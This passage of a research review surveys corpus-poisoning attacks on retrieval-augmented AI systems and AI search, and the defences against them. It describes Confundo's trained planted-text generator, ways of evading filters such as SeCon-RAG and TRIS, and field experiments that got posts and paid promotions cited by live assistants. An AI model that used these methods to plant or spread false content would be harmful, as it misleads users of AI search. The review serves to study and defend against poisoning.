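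Complexity did not protect agents that retrieve past requests as examples. AgentPoison and adapted versions of the document attacks all had high success rates against them, because these agents also retrieve by similarity. Systems that retrieve images with text were vulnerable too. The images and texts in their databases often matched only loosely, so an attacker could change only the text.

### Confundo's trained generator

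Hu and colleagues showed that older attacks do badly in a more realistic system, then built one that works well there, called Confundo. Confundo is a small language model (0.6 billion parameters) trained by reinforcement learning to write planted texts. The attacker cannot query the target or see how it is configured. During training, other models stand in for the target's retriever and generator. The reward rises when a text is retrieved, produces the intended answer, reads fluently, and keeps working after simulated chunking and rewording.

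With one planted text per question, Confundo succeeded on 88% of the Harry Potter targets and AuthChain on 54%. Confundo's texts averaged 31 words and AuthChain's 115. Rewording the questions lowered Confundo's success rate by seven points. When the researchers removed the training for chunking and rewording, the rate fell from 88% to 59% with Llama 3 and to 62% with Qwen3. The retriever still returned 91% of these texts, so most of the loss came after retrieval.

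The method also worked for other aims. On controversial questions, it raised a Qwen3 system's share of negative answers from 6% to 60%, while FlippedRAG and Topic-FlipRAG, two attacks designed to shift opinions, reached at most 10%. A writer trained on one set of questions also worked on new ones, with a moderate drop in success. On news questions, its success rate fell from 83% on those it had seen in training to 74% on those it had not seen.

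The paper therefore lowers the estimated threat from earlier attacks and then introduces a stronger attack. Hu and colleagues argue for doing both, because an operator who tests a system with a weak attack may wrongly conclude that it is safe. Their argument is reasonable, because chunking is not much of a defence if it stops only attackers who have not prepared for it, and they can easily simulate it.

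But the same design also favours Confundo, which was trained to withstand chunking and rewording, while the older attacks were not adjusted for either. The comparison shows what such training can achieve, but it is weaker evidence that Confundo's method is better than a modest revision of AuthChain or CRCP would be. Confundo's main tests also used one of the three retrievers it was trained on, although retrievers not used in training also returned its texts nearly every time.

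Hu and colleagues also propose a defensive use. A website's owner could add misleading text, hidden from human visitors, so that anyone who copied the page into a RAG system without permission would get wrong answers. They tried this on the home page of an invented academic. Of 40 questions that a system could answer from the unprotected page, it could answer only two from the protected one.

This would be an awkward form of protection, because a search assistant that the owner welcomes might read the same hidden text and give its users false information about a real person. A scraper that kept only the visible text would also avoid the poison. The experiment is perhaps more useful as evidence that planted text can still reach the answer after a long page is split into chunks in the usual way.

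### SeCon-RAG: removing suspicious documents and contradictions

Some operators may want a defence designed for poisoning, such as *SeCon-RAG* (Si, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), which filters documents in two stages. A team led from the Institute of Software at the Chinese Academy of Sciences developed it.

The first stage looks for planted texts that resemble one another. It groups documents by their embeddings and flags any that lie unusually close to the centre of a group, as copies written for one question often do. (The printed formula would instead flag documents far from the centre, but the written description seems to be correct.) A language model also identifies each document's purpose, the people and things it mentions and the relations it describes, and compares the result with ten documents that the researchers checked by hand. The system removes a document only if both tests flag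 it, which reduces the risk of losing useful material.

In the second stage, the language model checks each retrieved document against the question, the other documents and its own knowledge. It then answers from the documents it classifies as trustworthy.

At the heaviest level of poisoning, SeCon-RAG reduced PoisonedRAG's success rate with GPT-4o from 82% to 2% on HotpotQA and from 68% to zero on Natural Questions. The attack's highest success rate at that level, across five models and three question sets, was 11%. SeCon-RAG was less effective against lighter poisoning with a weaker model. At the 20% level with Qwen-7B, the attack still succeeded on 18% to 22% of targets, probably because a single planted text has no near copies that would make it easier to detect.

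The second stage provides most of the protection. In tests with Mistral-12B on heavily poisoned HotpotQA, the attack succeeded 8% of the time against the full system, 25% without the first stage and 56% without the second. The defence therefore depends on how well the model can judge a claim.

It is also slower than TrustRAG, an earlier defence that likewise combines clustering with consistency checks. One batch of heavily poisoned Natural Questions took 1.06 minutes, compared with 0.67 for TrustRAG. Si and colleagues put the difference at ten seconds, but these times differ by about 23. An operator would also have to find and maintain the verified documents.

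Si and colleagues' main experiments used PoisonedRAG and a prompt-injection attack, neither of which adapts to the defence. Nie and colleagues ran a harder test, using CRCP against SeCon-RAG with four models and three question sets, and the attack succeeded on 65% to 79% of targets. It succeeded on 68% to 79% against TrustRAG, which had held all 13 attacks in the Nankai benchmark to success rates of 6% or less on Natural Questions. CRCP's designers aimed it at chunking and reranking, not at these defences, so an attacker who prepared for the defences might do better.

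### TRIS: three checks on the retrieved passages

Bin Munir, Ononto and colleagues (2026), in *TRIS*, from the University of Texas at Dallas, place their defence between the retriever and the generator, so an operator does not have to change either. It has three layers:

- **Clustering** embeds the retrieved passages again with a different model, sorts them into groups and keeps only the largest group.
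- **The overlap check** compares the first 20 tokens of each passage with the question, and discards a passage that repeats too much of it.
- **The contradiction check** asks a language model to answer without any documents, then removes passages that strongly contradict its answer. If the model is unsure, the passage stays.

The recommended setting uses the first two layers and calls the third only when they disagree. With 50 passages retrieved, it reduced black-box PoisonedRAG's success from 67% to 3% on Natural Questions, from 87% to 14% on HotpotQA and from 64% to 4% on MS-MARCO. The researchers also tested the layers separately on Natural Questions:

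| Layers in use | Black-box attack | White-box attack | Added time per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67% | about 74% | none |
| Clustering | 33% | 57% | 0.01 seconds |
| Overlap | 4% | about 71% | 0.01 seconds |
| Clustering and overlap | 3% | 53% | 0.01 seconds |
| Clustering and contradiction | 11% | 28% | 2.3 seconds |
| All three | 9% | 28% | 15.2 seconds |

Almost all of the protection against the black-box attack comes from the overlap check, which works because that attack repeats the question. The check does little against a white-box attacker, whose wording need not resemble the question. Using all three layers protected less well against the black-box attack than using two, because the contradiction check sometimes removed genuine passages.

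Unlike Si and colleagues, the Texas researchers tested an attacker who knows how the defence works. This attacker paraphrased the question in the planted text to avoid the overlap check. The change barely affected retrieval, and an average of 4.97 of the five planted texts still reached the top 50. On Natural Questions, the attack succeeded 32% of the time against the first two layers and 15% when the contradiction check was added as a third. That check took a further 16 to 19 seconds per question. In a smaller test of 30 questions, the researchers placed the planted texts at the top of the context, and the attack succeeded 57% of the time against two layers and 40% against all three.

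Bin Munir and colleagues did not test an attacker who also knows which embedding model does the clustering, or one who knows every threshold. They call this the most important remaining gap.

The defence also failed when the system retrieved only five passages, the number used in many of the attack experiments, with the attack succeeding 85% to 93% of the time. The researchers attribute this to unreliable clustering with so few passages. A rule that keeps the largest group will also keep the poisoned passages if the attacker supplied most of those retrieved.

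The contradiction check is weak on recent events. It abstained on all ten questions about events after the model's training, so it removed no genuine passages but also could not recognise false ones. The other two layers still caught all the planted texts in that test, which did not include an attacker who paraphrased.

*Reliability Stress Testing of RAG Retrieval under Query-Relevant Corpus Poisoning* found that a simpler filter, which rejects passages with very high word overlap, removed those that copied the full question, but stricter thresholds could also remove much of the legitimate evidence. Reranking for variety did not change how often planted documents appeared.

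### Optimised web pages and general guardrails

Planted text can be a whole web page that resembles ordinary content written to attract AI assistants, rather than a short artificial passage. Zheng, Zhao and Yang (2026), from Tsinghua University's Shenzhen graduate school and the University of Hong Kong, studied such pages in *Counter-GEO-Bench*. For each of 247 questions, they took five real sources and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 rewrite one of them twice. Both versions were clearer and sounded more authoritative, but one kept the facts and the other added a false claim. Comparing the two separates the effect of misinformation from that of better presentation.

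Their pipeline includes many of the obstacles that defeated earlier attacks. It cuts pages into overlapping 512-token chunks, combines word matching with embeddings, and reranks up to 50 candidates to leave 12. Even so, the false claim influenced the answers often enough for an average success rate of 55.7% over three models. (A hedged or mixed answer counted as half a success.)

A relevant page that repeats its claim in natural prose seems to pass through chunking and reranking without any special preparation. The test made this easier because each question had only five sources, so the altered page faced little competition for a place. The researchers also kept only convincing rewrites, the 27% of false versions that passed their quality check.

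The team compared four defences. Two are classifiers that detect harmful content, IBM's Granite Guardian and Meta's Llama Guard 3, which the team used to screen each retrieved chunk. The third, a fact-checking tool from NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails, prompts the answering model to check whether the retrieved text supports its draft answer. The fourth is the team's own C-GEO Guard, a much smaller model trained on examples of distorted pages.

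Granite Guardian lowered the success rate by 1.7 percentage points, which was not statistically significant, and Llama Guard lowered it by 3.2 points. Both flagged fewer than 1% of the chunks from distorted pages, which is unsurprising because a false claim about a product contains nothing violent or abusive. Filters on agent memory had similar trouble with plain false statements.

NVIDIA's tool can miss attacks for a different reason, which is that an answer repeating a planted claim agrees with the retrieved text. With Qwen 3.5, it blocked 3.2% of answers under attack and 4.9% of answers from clean sources. With Llama 4, it blocked 98.4% of the clean answers, which made it useless.

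C-GEO Guard turns each chunk into an embedding e and compares it with the average embedding cₖ of each known type of manipulation:

score(e) = maxₖ (e · cₖ)

The guard blocks any chunk whose score reaches a set threshold. This lowered the attacks' average success rate by 26.5 points, to about 29%, and barely changed the quality of the answers. The guard had been trained on pages rewritten by the same model as the test pages, so the researchers also tried it on pages rewritten by GPT-5.5. It cut the success rate by 60% in relative terms on those pages, compared with 48% on the original test pages.

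Testing the guard on pages from a second rewriting model is a useful check that it had not simply learned Claude's style. An attacker who adapts would be a harder test, because neither model wrote its pages to get past the guard. Zheng and colleagues have published C-GEO Guard, so an attacker could download it and test a page against it before putting the page online.

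## Whether an outsider can get text into the corpus

The case for treating corpus poisoning as a realistic threat rests on four premises:

1. The system indexes text that its operator does not control.
2. An outsider can publish where the system looks.
3. The system selects the outsider's text for the intended question.
4. The answer adopts what the text claims.

Laboratory studies mostly test the last two conditions and assume the first two, that the text enters the store and that it stays there. P(written) is the chance that both of these hold. How likely each one is depends on the kind of collection.

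### Four kinds of collection

| Collection | Indexes text the operator does not control? | Can an outsider publish there? | Will the system select the text? | Will the answer adopt it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed company collection | Only if it imports outside material | Rarely, without an insider or a stolen account | Probably, on subjects with few documents | Probably, if nothing contradicts it |
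| Collection with many contributors | Yes, in part | Yes, with a contributor's account | Depends on competing entries | Depends on competing entries |
| Documents a user imports | Yes | Only if the user accepts the file | Probably, if the collection is small | Depends on the other files |
| Open-web search | Yes | Yes, on many sites | Uncertain, with so many competing pages | Uncertain |

Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026), in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, call the assumption that an attacker has write access "often unrealistic for proprietary or curated stores". The operator of such a store knows its sources in advance and limits who can add to them. But a collection that a company calls internal may still include customer emails or suppliers' catalogues, so the operator has to check where each document comes from.

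In a collection with many contributors, the attacker may be allowed to add text. A seller on a shopping site, for instance, supplies the product descriptions that the site's assistant searches. The operator has some protection because it knows which account supplied each text and can suspend that account.

Imported documents usually expose only one user at a time to attack, but the attacker may need very little skill. When a recruiter asks an assistant to compare 40 job applications, all 40 applicants have put text into the corpus, and each has a motive to manipulate the ranking.

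On the open web, almost anyone can publish a page, but getting a search engine to return it is hard enough to support a search-optimisation industry that Zhang and colleagues put at more than $80 billion a year. Research on generative engine optimization (GEO) has often skipped this retrieval step. *SAGEO Arena* (2026) points out that earlier evaluations mostly gave the model a fixed set of documents and assumed that a rewritten page would still be among them.

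### What AI search cites, and who can publish there

Liu, Hong and colleagues (2026) at Fudan University in Shanghai tested the second and third premises on live services in *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations*. They assume a publisher who can only open ordinary accounts on public sites, post by hand and use AI search like anyone else. The study is due to appear at the NDSS security symposium in March 2027.

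To find out which sites AI search uses as sources, the researchers first put 120 questions to ten services in March 2026: ChatGPT, Google AI, Grok, Perplexity, Doubao, DeepSeek, Kimi, Qwen, Yuanbao and Baidu's Wenxin. The questions were divided equally among four categories: products, technical documentation, news, and experiences or opinions. The answers contained 17,211 citations to 6,356 domains.

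The 20 most-cited domains supplied 70.8% of Wenxin's citations but only 20.5% of DeepSeek's. Some services favoured their owners' sites. Baidu's domains supplied 24.4% of Wenxin's citations, 13.7 times their share on the other services. The ratio was 13.5 for ByteDance's domains on Doubao and 6.3 for Tencent's on Yuanbao.

On average, ordinary users could publish on 8.2 of a service's ten most-cited domains. This counts domains that accept public posts, so professional editors may still have produced the cited pages.

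In April, the team tried to open three accounts on each of 22 publishing platforms linked to often-cited domains, and to publish up to 20 harmless posts from each account. At 15 of the platforms, the barriers to both opening an account and posting were low or medium. Eighteen platforms either reviewed posts within minutes or had no visible review. Obstacles on the more restrictive platforms included identity checks, certification, minimum reputation requirements and rules that only media partners could publish. Some platforms that were easy to join limited daily posts or hid posts from suspicious accounts.

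The researchers chose these 22 platforms partly by total citations, so they are not a random sample of the web. Grok alone supplied 36% of those citations because it cited about 52 pages per question. The result shows that many prominent sources are open to newcomers, but it does not measure what share of cited pages an outsider could have written.

### From a post to an answer

The Fudan team then published 27 articles of its own, covering three topics on each of nine platforms. Each article contained distinctive names and numbers, called markers, so that the researchers could trace any effect. They first checked that the AI services and ordinary web search did not already return these markers. After publishing the articles, they questioned all ten services every day for a week.

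The first topic was an invented engineering concept. The second was a real debate about whether AI will replace junior programmers within five years, and the third was an invented keyboard.

| Topic | Services that cited a post | Answers citing a post, after the first citation | Answers containing a marker, after the first citation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented concept | 8 of 10 | 62.9% | 32.2% |
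| Real debate | 3 of 10 | 18.8% | 3.5% |
| Invented product | 3 of 10 | 36.4% | 4.7% |

The last two columns cover each service from the day it first cited a post and leave out services that never did. Over the whole week and all ten services, 17.5% of 1,004 answers cited a post and 7.5% contained a marker. If the answers were spread evenly over the topics, about 39% of answers on the concept cited a post, compared with 9% on the product and 5% on the debate.

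The headline result of eight services out of ten came from questions about a concept that existed only in the researchers' posts. The services had little else to retrieve, which made the third premise unusually easy to meet. The keyboard was also invented, but only three services cited it, probably because questions about which keyboard to buy also bring up pages about real ones. Liu and colleagues do not claim to know what caused the drop, since the topic, the competition and the type of question all changed together.

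Results were stronger for ten more invented topics, including a toy, a bookshop and a theme park. With three posts for each topic, nine of the ten produced a citation or a marker within a week. The exception was a storage box whose name the services seem to have misread. Overall, 32.4% of 2,100 answers cited a post and 28.8% contained a marker. DeepSeek cited none of the posts in either experiment.

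Doubao cited the invented concept on the first day after publication, while citations by ChatGPT and Wenxin built up over days three to five. After day 11, the researchers deleted the original 27 articles and kept asking their questions for four more days. Citations became less frequent but did not stop, and Doubao still cited the deleted articles on the invented concept. Deleting a false post from a publishing platform may therefore not remove it from AI search straight away.

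### The choice of site

In another experiment, Liu and colleagues compared sites that AI search often cited with sites it rarely or never cited. They wrote five pairs of articles about little-known travel destinations, matching each pair in structure, length and timing. They put one article of each pair on an often-cited platform and the other on a rarely cited one. In all five pairs, the article on the often-cited platform produced a citation or a marker first.

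The researchers then added more articles on the rarely cited sites until one had an effect. The best of these sites needed 20 articles. The worst, the researchers' own self-hosted WordPress site, received no citation within a week even after 40 posts. This result bears on the second premise because an outsider can publish most easily on their own site.

According to the abstract, one article on a favoured platform had "greater citation impact" than more than 20 posts elsewhere. The experiment measured only how many posts it took to produce a first visible sign. The researchers also acknowledge that five pairs are too few to establish how many posts on a bad site equal one on a good site.

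Publishing more articles on a favoured site seemed to increase citations, with diminishing returns. Across six invented products, citations rose from 24 for the product with one article to 128 for the one with 20. Since each number of articles was tested with a different product, some of the difference may be due to the products themselves.

### A $14 purchase

Liu and colleagues also found 13 companies that sell this kind of visibility, eight of them serving the Chinese market. They paid one company $14 to promote an invented research topic. Within 28 minutes, it had put 13 posts on five public platforms. An hour later, Doubao cited one of the posts and repeated markers that had not appeared in any answer before the purchase.

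The vendor used existing accounts whose earlier posts covered unrelated types of business, so the buyer was paying partly for publishing histories that a newcomer would lack. The case firmly connects a payment to an answer, but it covers one purchase, one invented topic and one service that cited it, so it does not establish a success rate for the industry.

Liu and colleagues' experiments show that ordinary posts can reach AI answers. They write that they do not show "reliable targeted manipulation of arbitrary answers, rankings, or recommendations". It would be much harder for an attacker to produce a particular false answer to a popular question.

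### Search engines that filter the attacker's own site

*Unveiling the Resilience of LLM-Enhanced Search Engines against Black-Hat SEO Manipulation* (Chen, Hong and colleagues, 2026), by several of the same authors, examined websites that the attacker controls and gives more reason for confidence in AI search. Black-hat search engine optimization (SEO) uses deceptive methods to raise a page's position in search results. According to Zheng and colleagues' summary of the study, the retrieval stage filtered out 98.2% of traditional black-hat SEO, but tactics aimed at language models still reached the stage where the model writes its summary.

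The filtering is a strong defence against old methods. If it worked equally well on every page, an attacker with 1,000 such pages would get about 18 past the retrieval stage, and those would still have to influence the answer.

The result is consistent with the Fudan posting experiments, where the self-hosted site also failed. A new website has no reputation, but a post on an established platform benefits from the platform's reputation even if no editor has read it. A filter that judges mainly by site would have trouble rejecting such a post without also rejecting the platform's useful pages.

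### A fictitious wristband and the regulator's response

China Central Television (CCTV) covered the problem in its annual national consumer-rights broadcast on 15 March 2026. The broadcast showed a paid GEO service getting major AI assistants to recommend a fictitious fitness wristband as the best in its category within days. The main evidence was the service's ranked product lists.

The broadcast is good evidence that all four premises can hold at once on services the public uses, but much weaker evidence of how often they do, since a television demonstration needs only one success. The product was also fictitious, like most of the Fudan topics, although this one had to compete with real products.

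China already had rules that covered some of this conduct. The Advertising Law requires advertising to be identifiable as advertising, and an enforcement guide issued in August 2024 applies this requirement to unlabelled online content that promotes goods or services. On 30 April 2026, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the national internet regulator, launched a campaign against the misuse of AI applications. In its second bulletin on the campaign, published on 2 September, it named malicious marketing through GEO as a form of AI data poisoning.

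The advertising rule does not depend on whether a claim is false. An accurate article that promotes a client without a label is still covert advertising, and a filter that looks for false statements would miss it. A false article with no commercial purpose may fall outside the rule. Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) add in *GEOHUNTER* that the official actions target individual vendors and articles, not the operations that publish articles in large numbers.

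### A promotion network on three platforms

Tang and colleagues, mostly at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), studied one such operation. They ordered two articles about a fictitious company from a GEO vendor, and so identified two accounts that definitely published paid articles. They then looked up the other companies those accounts promoted, found more accounts promoting the same companies, and repeated the process.

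The researchers counted an account as part of the network if it had published since the start of 2025 and showed at least one sign of coordination. It might promote several clients, share a title with another account promoting the same client, or post about a client within a day of at least two other accounts. By 23 October 2026, they had found 3,755 accounts on the Chinese platforms Bilibili, Baidu's Baijiahao and 360kuai. They analysed 1,985 of these accounts and classed 466,357 of their articles as paid promotion.

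The Bilibili accounts had a median of nine followers, so most of their articles would reach few people unless a search engine or an assistant found them. Ranked recommendation articles rose from 16% of promotions on the main Bilibili accounts in 2024 to 57% in 2025, as Chinese assistants were adding web search.

Membership of the network is inferred for all but the two original accounts. An annotator checked 72 accounts and judged that 92.3% of those the rule accepted did belong to the network. But only seven of the 72 were ordinary accounts, and the rule wrongly accepted five of them, so the count may include some unrelated marketers. The search also missed part of the network, because it could find only accounts that named a known client in a title.

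#### Three levels of attribution

To see whether the articles reached AI answers, the researchers asked nine Chinese and American assistants for recommendations in nine product and service categories. They could retrieve 1,580 of the pages that the assistants cited, and they traced these to the network by three standards:

| Level | Pages that count | Share of cited pages |
|---|---|---|
| Strict | Pages written by an account in the network | 4.5% |
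| Extended | The above, plus copies on other sites, matched by title or author's name | 7.2% |
| Broad | The above, plus any page that names the client | 20% |

The broad standard includes genuine news and reviews. None of the pages ChatGPT cited met the strict or extended standard, but 16% met the broad one. Tang and colleagues say that every assistant they tested cited the network's articles, but for ChatGPT the evidence is only that it cited pages naming the clients. Removing genuine news outlets and mistaken matches lowered the strict share to 3.9% and the extended share to 5.8%.

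Wenxin had the highest share at the strict level, 18%, and reached the articles mainly through Baijiahao, which has the same owner. DeepSeek's share was 0% at the strict level and 2% at the extended level. The tests did not include Doubao because it blocks access from outside mainland China.

The researchers based their questions on the titles of the network's own articles, so they tested the topics the network had targeted most. These shares therefore do not describe AI search in general.

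#### Did the articles change the answers?

In a larger test, the researchers chose 14 clients with long campaigns and asked eight assistants for recommendations in each client's category. The assistants named the client in 52% of 334 answers and a leading brand in the same category in 68%. The gap was not statistically significant once the researchers allowed for similarities among answers to the same question.

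Nobody knows what the 52% rate for companies that pay for promotion would have been without the articles. A company that can afford a campaign lasting months may also have real customers and press coverage, which could raise the rate too. The number of articles about a client did not predict how often the assistants named it, either among these 14 clients or in a separate test of 40 others.

An earlier set of answers does show a connection with citations. The assistants named the client 59% of the time when at least one cited page named it, and 15% of the time otherwise. But a well-known brand would tend to appear in both the sources and the answer, with or without a campaign, so Tang and colleagues describe all their results on assistants as associations.

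Researchers would need a comparison to measure the effect. They could, for example, invent 20 similar products, promote ten chosen at random and ask about all 20. The Fudan markers provide part of this comparison because they were absent before publication.

#### After the broadcast

The number of accounts in the network publishing promotions each month did not fall after CCTV's programme, but the style of the promotions changed. Ranked lists fell from 50% of promotions on the main Bilibili accounts in December 2025 to 18% in September 2026, while titles phrased as buyers' questions rose from 14% to 22%.

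One bicycle brand's campaign abruptly shifted away from rankings in the first days of September, around the time of the regulator's second bulletin. Of its 80 new articles, 71 were not rankings. Tang and colleagues say they cannot tell from the timing whether the network was avoiding enforcement or its clients had begun to want something else. Either way, a filter trained on ranked lists would soon have become less useful.

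The signs of coordination lasted longer. Articles moved between fixed pairs of accounts on different platforms with a median delay of 32 minutes. An assistant could use such patterns to treat 20 copied articles as one source. A program that processes each article separately would not detect these patterns.

#### How common optimised pages are

Besides paid networks, site owners can also rewrite their own pages to attract AI citations. In *GEO-Flag*, Chu, Leng and colleagues (2026), a team led from the CISPA research centre in Germany, trained a detector for such pages. They ran it on 10,095 pages that Google Search and a search-connected version of Gemini had returned for 1,000 real queries.

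The detector flagged 8.9% of the pages, and 16.4% of those with a stated modification date in 2026. Chu and colleagues call these figures estimates, because nobody can be certain how a live page was written. Since most pages are ordinary, even a low error rate can produce many false alarms. If the detector wrongly flagged a hypothetical 5% of unoptimised pages, more than half of the 898 flagged pages would be false alarms. The information on a flagged page may also be accurate.

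### Comments on pages that agents already read

Deep-research agents answer a question by running many web searches and writing a report with citations. Zhang and colleagues, at Cornell Tech in New York, found that these searches often return the same pages of user-generated content, such as Reddit discussions. An outsider could therefore add a comment to one of these pages instead of trying to make a new page rank well.

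The researchers ran 176 questions in 11 topic groups through three open-source agents. Between 17% and 23% of the retrieved addresses were on sites with user-generated content. For each agent, at least ten of the 11 groups had a page from such a site that came up for more than one question.

They did not alter any live page. Their software intercepted the search results and, whenever a chosen page appeared, added about 13 words promoting an invented product or business to the short extract that the agent received. With one altered page per topic, the text reached the agent in 57% to 76% of runs. For one agent, Co-STORM, the results multiply as follows:

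P(named in report) = P(text reaches agent) × P(named given text reaches agent) = 60.6% × 50.6% ≈ 30.7%

This experiment is closer to real conditions than most corpus-poisoning tests because a live search engine determined whether the page appeared. But it leaves out moderation by assuming that the comment stays on the page, which sets P(written) to 1. This omission matters most for Reddit, which supplied 54% to 71% of the user-generated pages the agents retrieved. In the Fudan tests, Reddit was among the stricter platforms, with reputation requirements for posting and a high risk of deletion.

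The researchers also looked for topics on which user-generated content was likely to appear, which favoured the attack. Even so, exposure was close to zero for two groups of questions about dietary supplements. Exposure may also differ greatly between commercial agents. User-generated pages made up 12.1% of the citations from Google's Gemini Deep Research but only three of 748 citations from OpenAI's equivalent. The team did not attack either product, because that would have meant publishing misleading text on the live web.

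After the researchers released an early version of the paper, several online communities reported that they had been targets of posts meant to influence AI answers, and one devoted to medical supplements changed its moderation. In a further simulation with 460 questions drawn from supplement forums, altering one page led the agent to recommend a non-existent compound 10% of the time.

Blocking all user-generated content stopped the attack but made the reports worse. For many questions, such as how to cancel a particular subscription, other customers' experience may be the most useful source.

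### Private and imported collections

The Fudan, UCLA and Cornell Tech studies all concern public web pages, so none of their rates applies to a company's private documents or to files on a user's computer. A private collection is harder to write to, but a false document that does get in may face less competition from other documents and stay longer. The first difference lowers the risk and the second may raise it, so nobody can estimate the overall risk from the public-web figures.

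An operator can measure part of the risk directly, with fewer ethical problems than researchers face on the public web. A company could send harmless documents with unique markers through each route open to outsiders, such as a support form or a supplier's upload page. It could record how many documents enter the index, how many the retriever returns for a suitable question and how many markers reach an answer. If, in an invented example, the system indexed 40 of 50 support messages, retrieved 10 and repeated the markers from 2, the attack would have worked 4% of the time by that route, whatever success rate the same text had in a laboratory.

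Testing each route separately is important because an average across routes could hide the weakest one. If nobody can upload to the main collection but the system indexes every email attachment, nearly all of the exposure to outsiders comes from attachments.

### Being cited, being repeated and replacing a good answer

A citation shows that a page reached the list of sources, but the answer may not use the page's content. After Perplexity first cited the Fudan posts on the invented concept, it cited them in 37% of its answers and never repeated a marker. Doubao cited them in 86% and repeated a marker in 66%.

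An answer can also repeat a claim without endorsing it. The bicycle brand in the UCLA study had spread a ranking of manufacturers that put it first. Wenxin repeated the ranking in two of three answers, and Gemini repeated it too. Google's AI Overviews put an established rival first and attributed the brand's title to commercial promotion. A count of answers containing the claim could treat all of these alike.

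Replacing a well-supported answer is a more serious effect, and the field studies provide much less evidence of it. The invented concept had no established answer to replace. The debate about junior programmers came closer to testing this because many people had already written about it. Only three of 85 answers contained a marker after the first citation, and the researchers did not measure whether any answer's conclusion changed.

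In an example from the Cornell Tech paper, an agent added a fictitious restaurant to a list that still included a well-known real one. An advertiser would gain from being one of several suggestions, but someone who wanted an assistant to give the wrong dose of a medicine would also have to keep the correct dose out of the answer or make the reader distrust it.

The UCLA researchers also asked whether a stock-advisory company from the network was reliable. Five of the 25 answers cited a promotional article from the network defending the company, but 19 mentioned the most important fact, that a regulator had penalised it.

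The Fudan team ruled out health, finance, politics and public safety to avoid misleading real users, although a replaced answer would do the most harm in these subjects.
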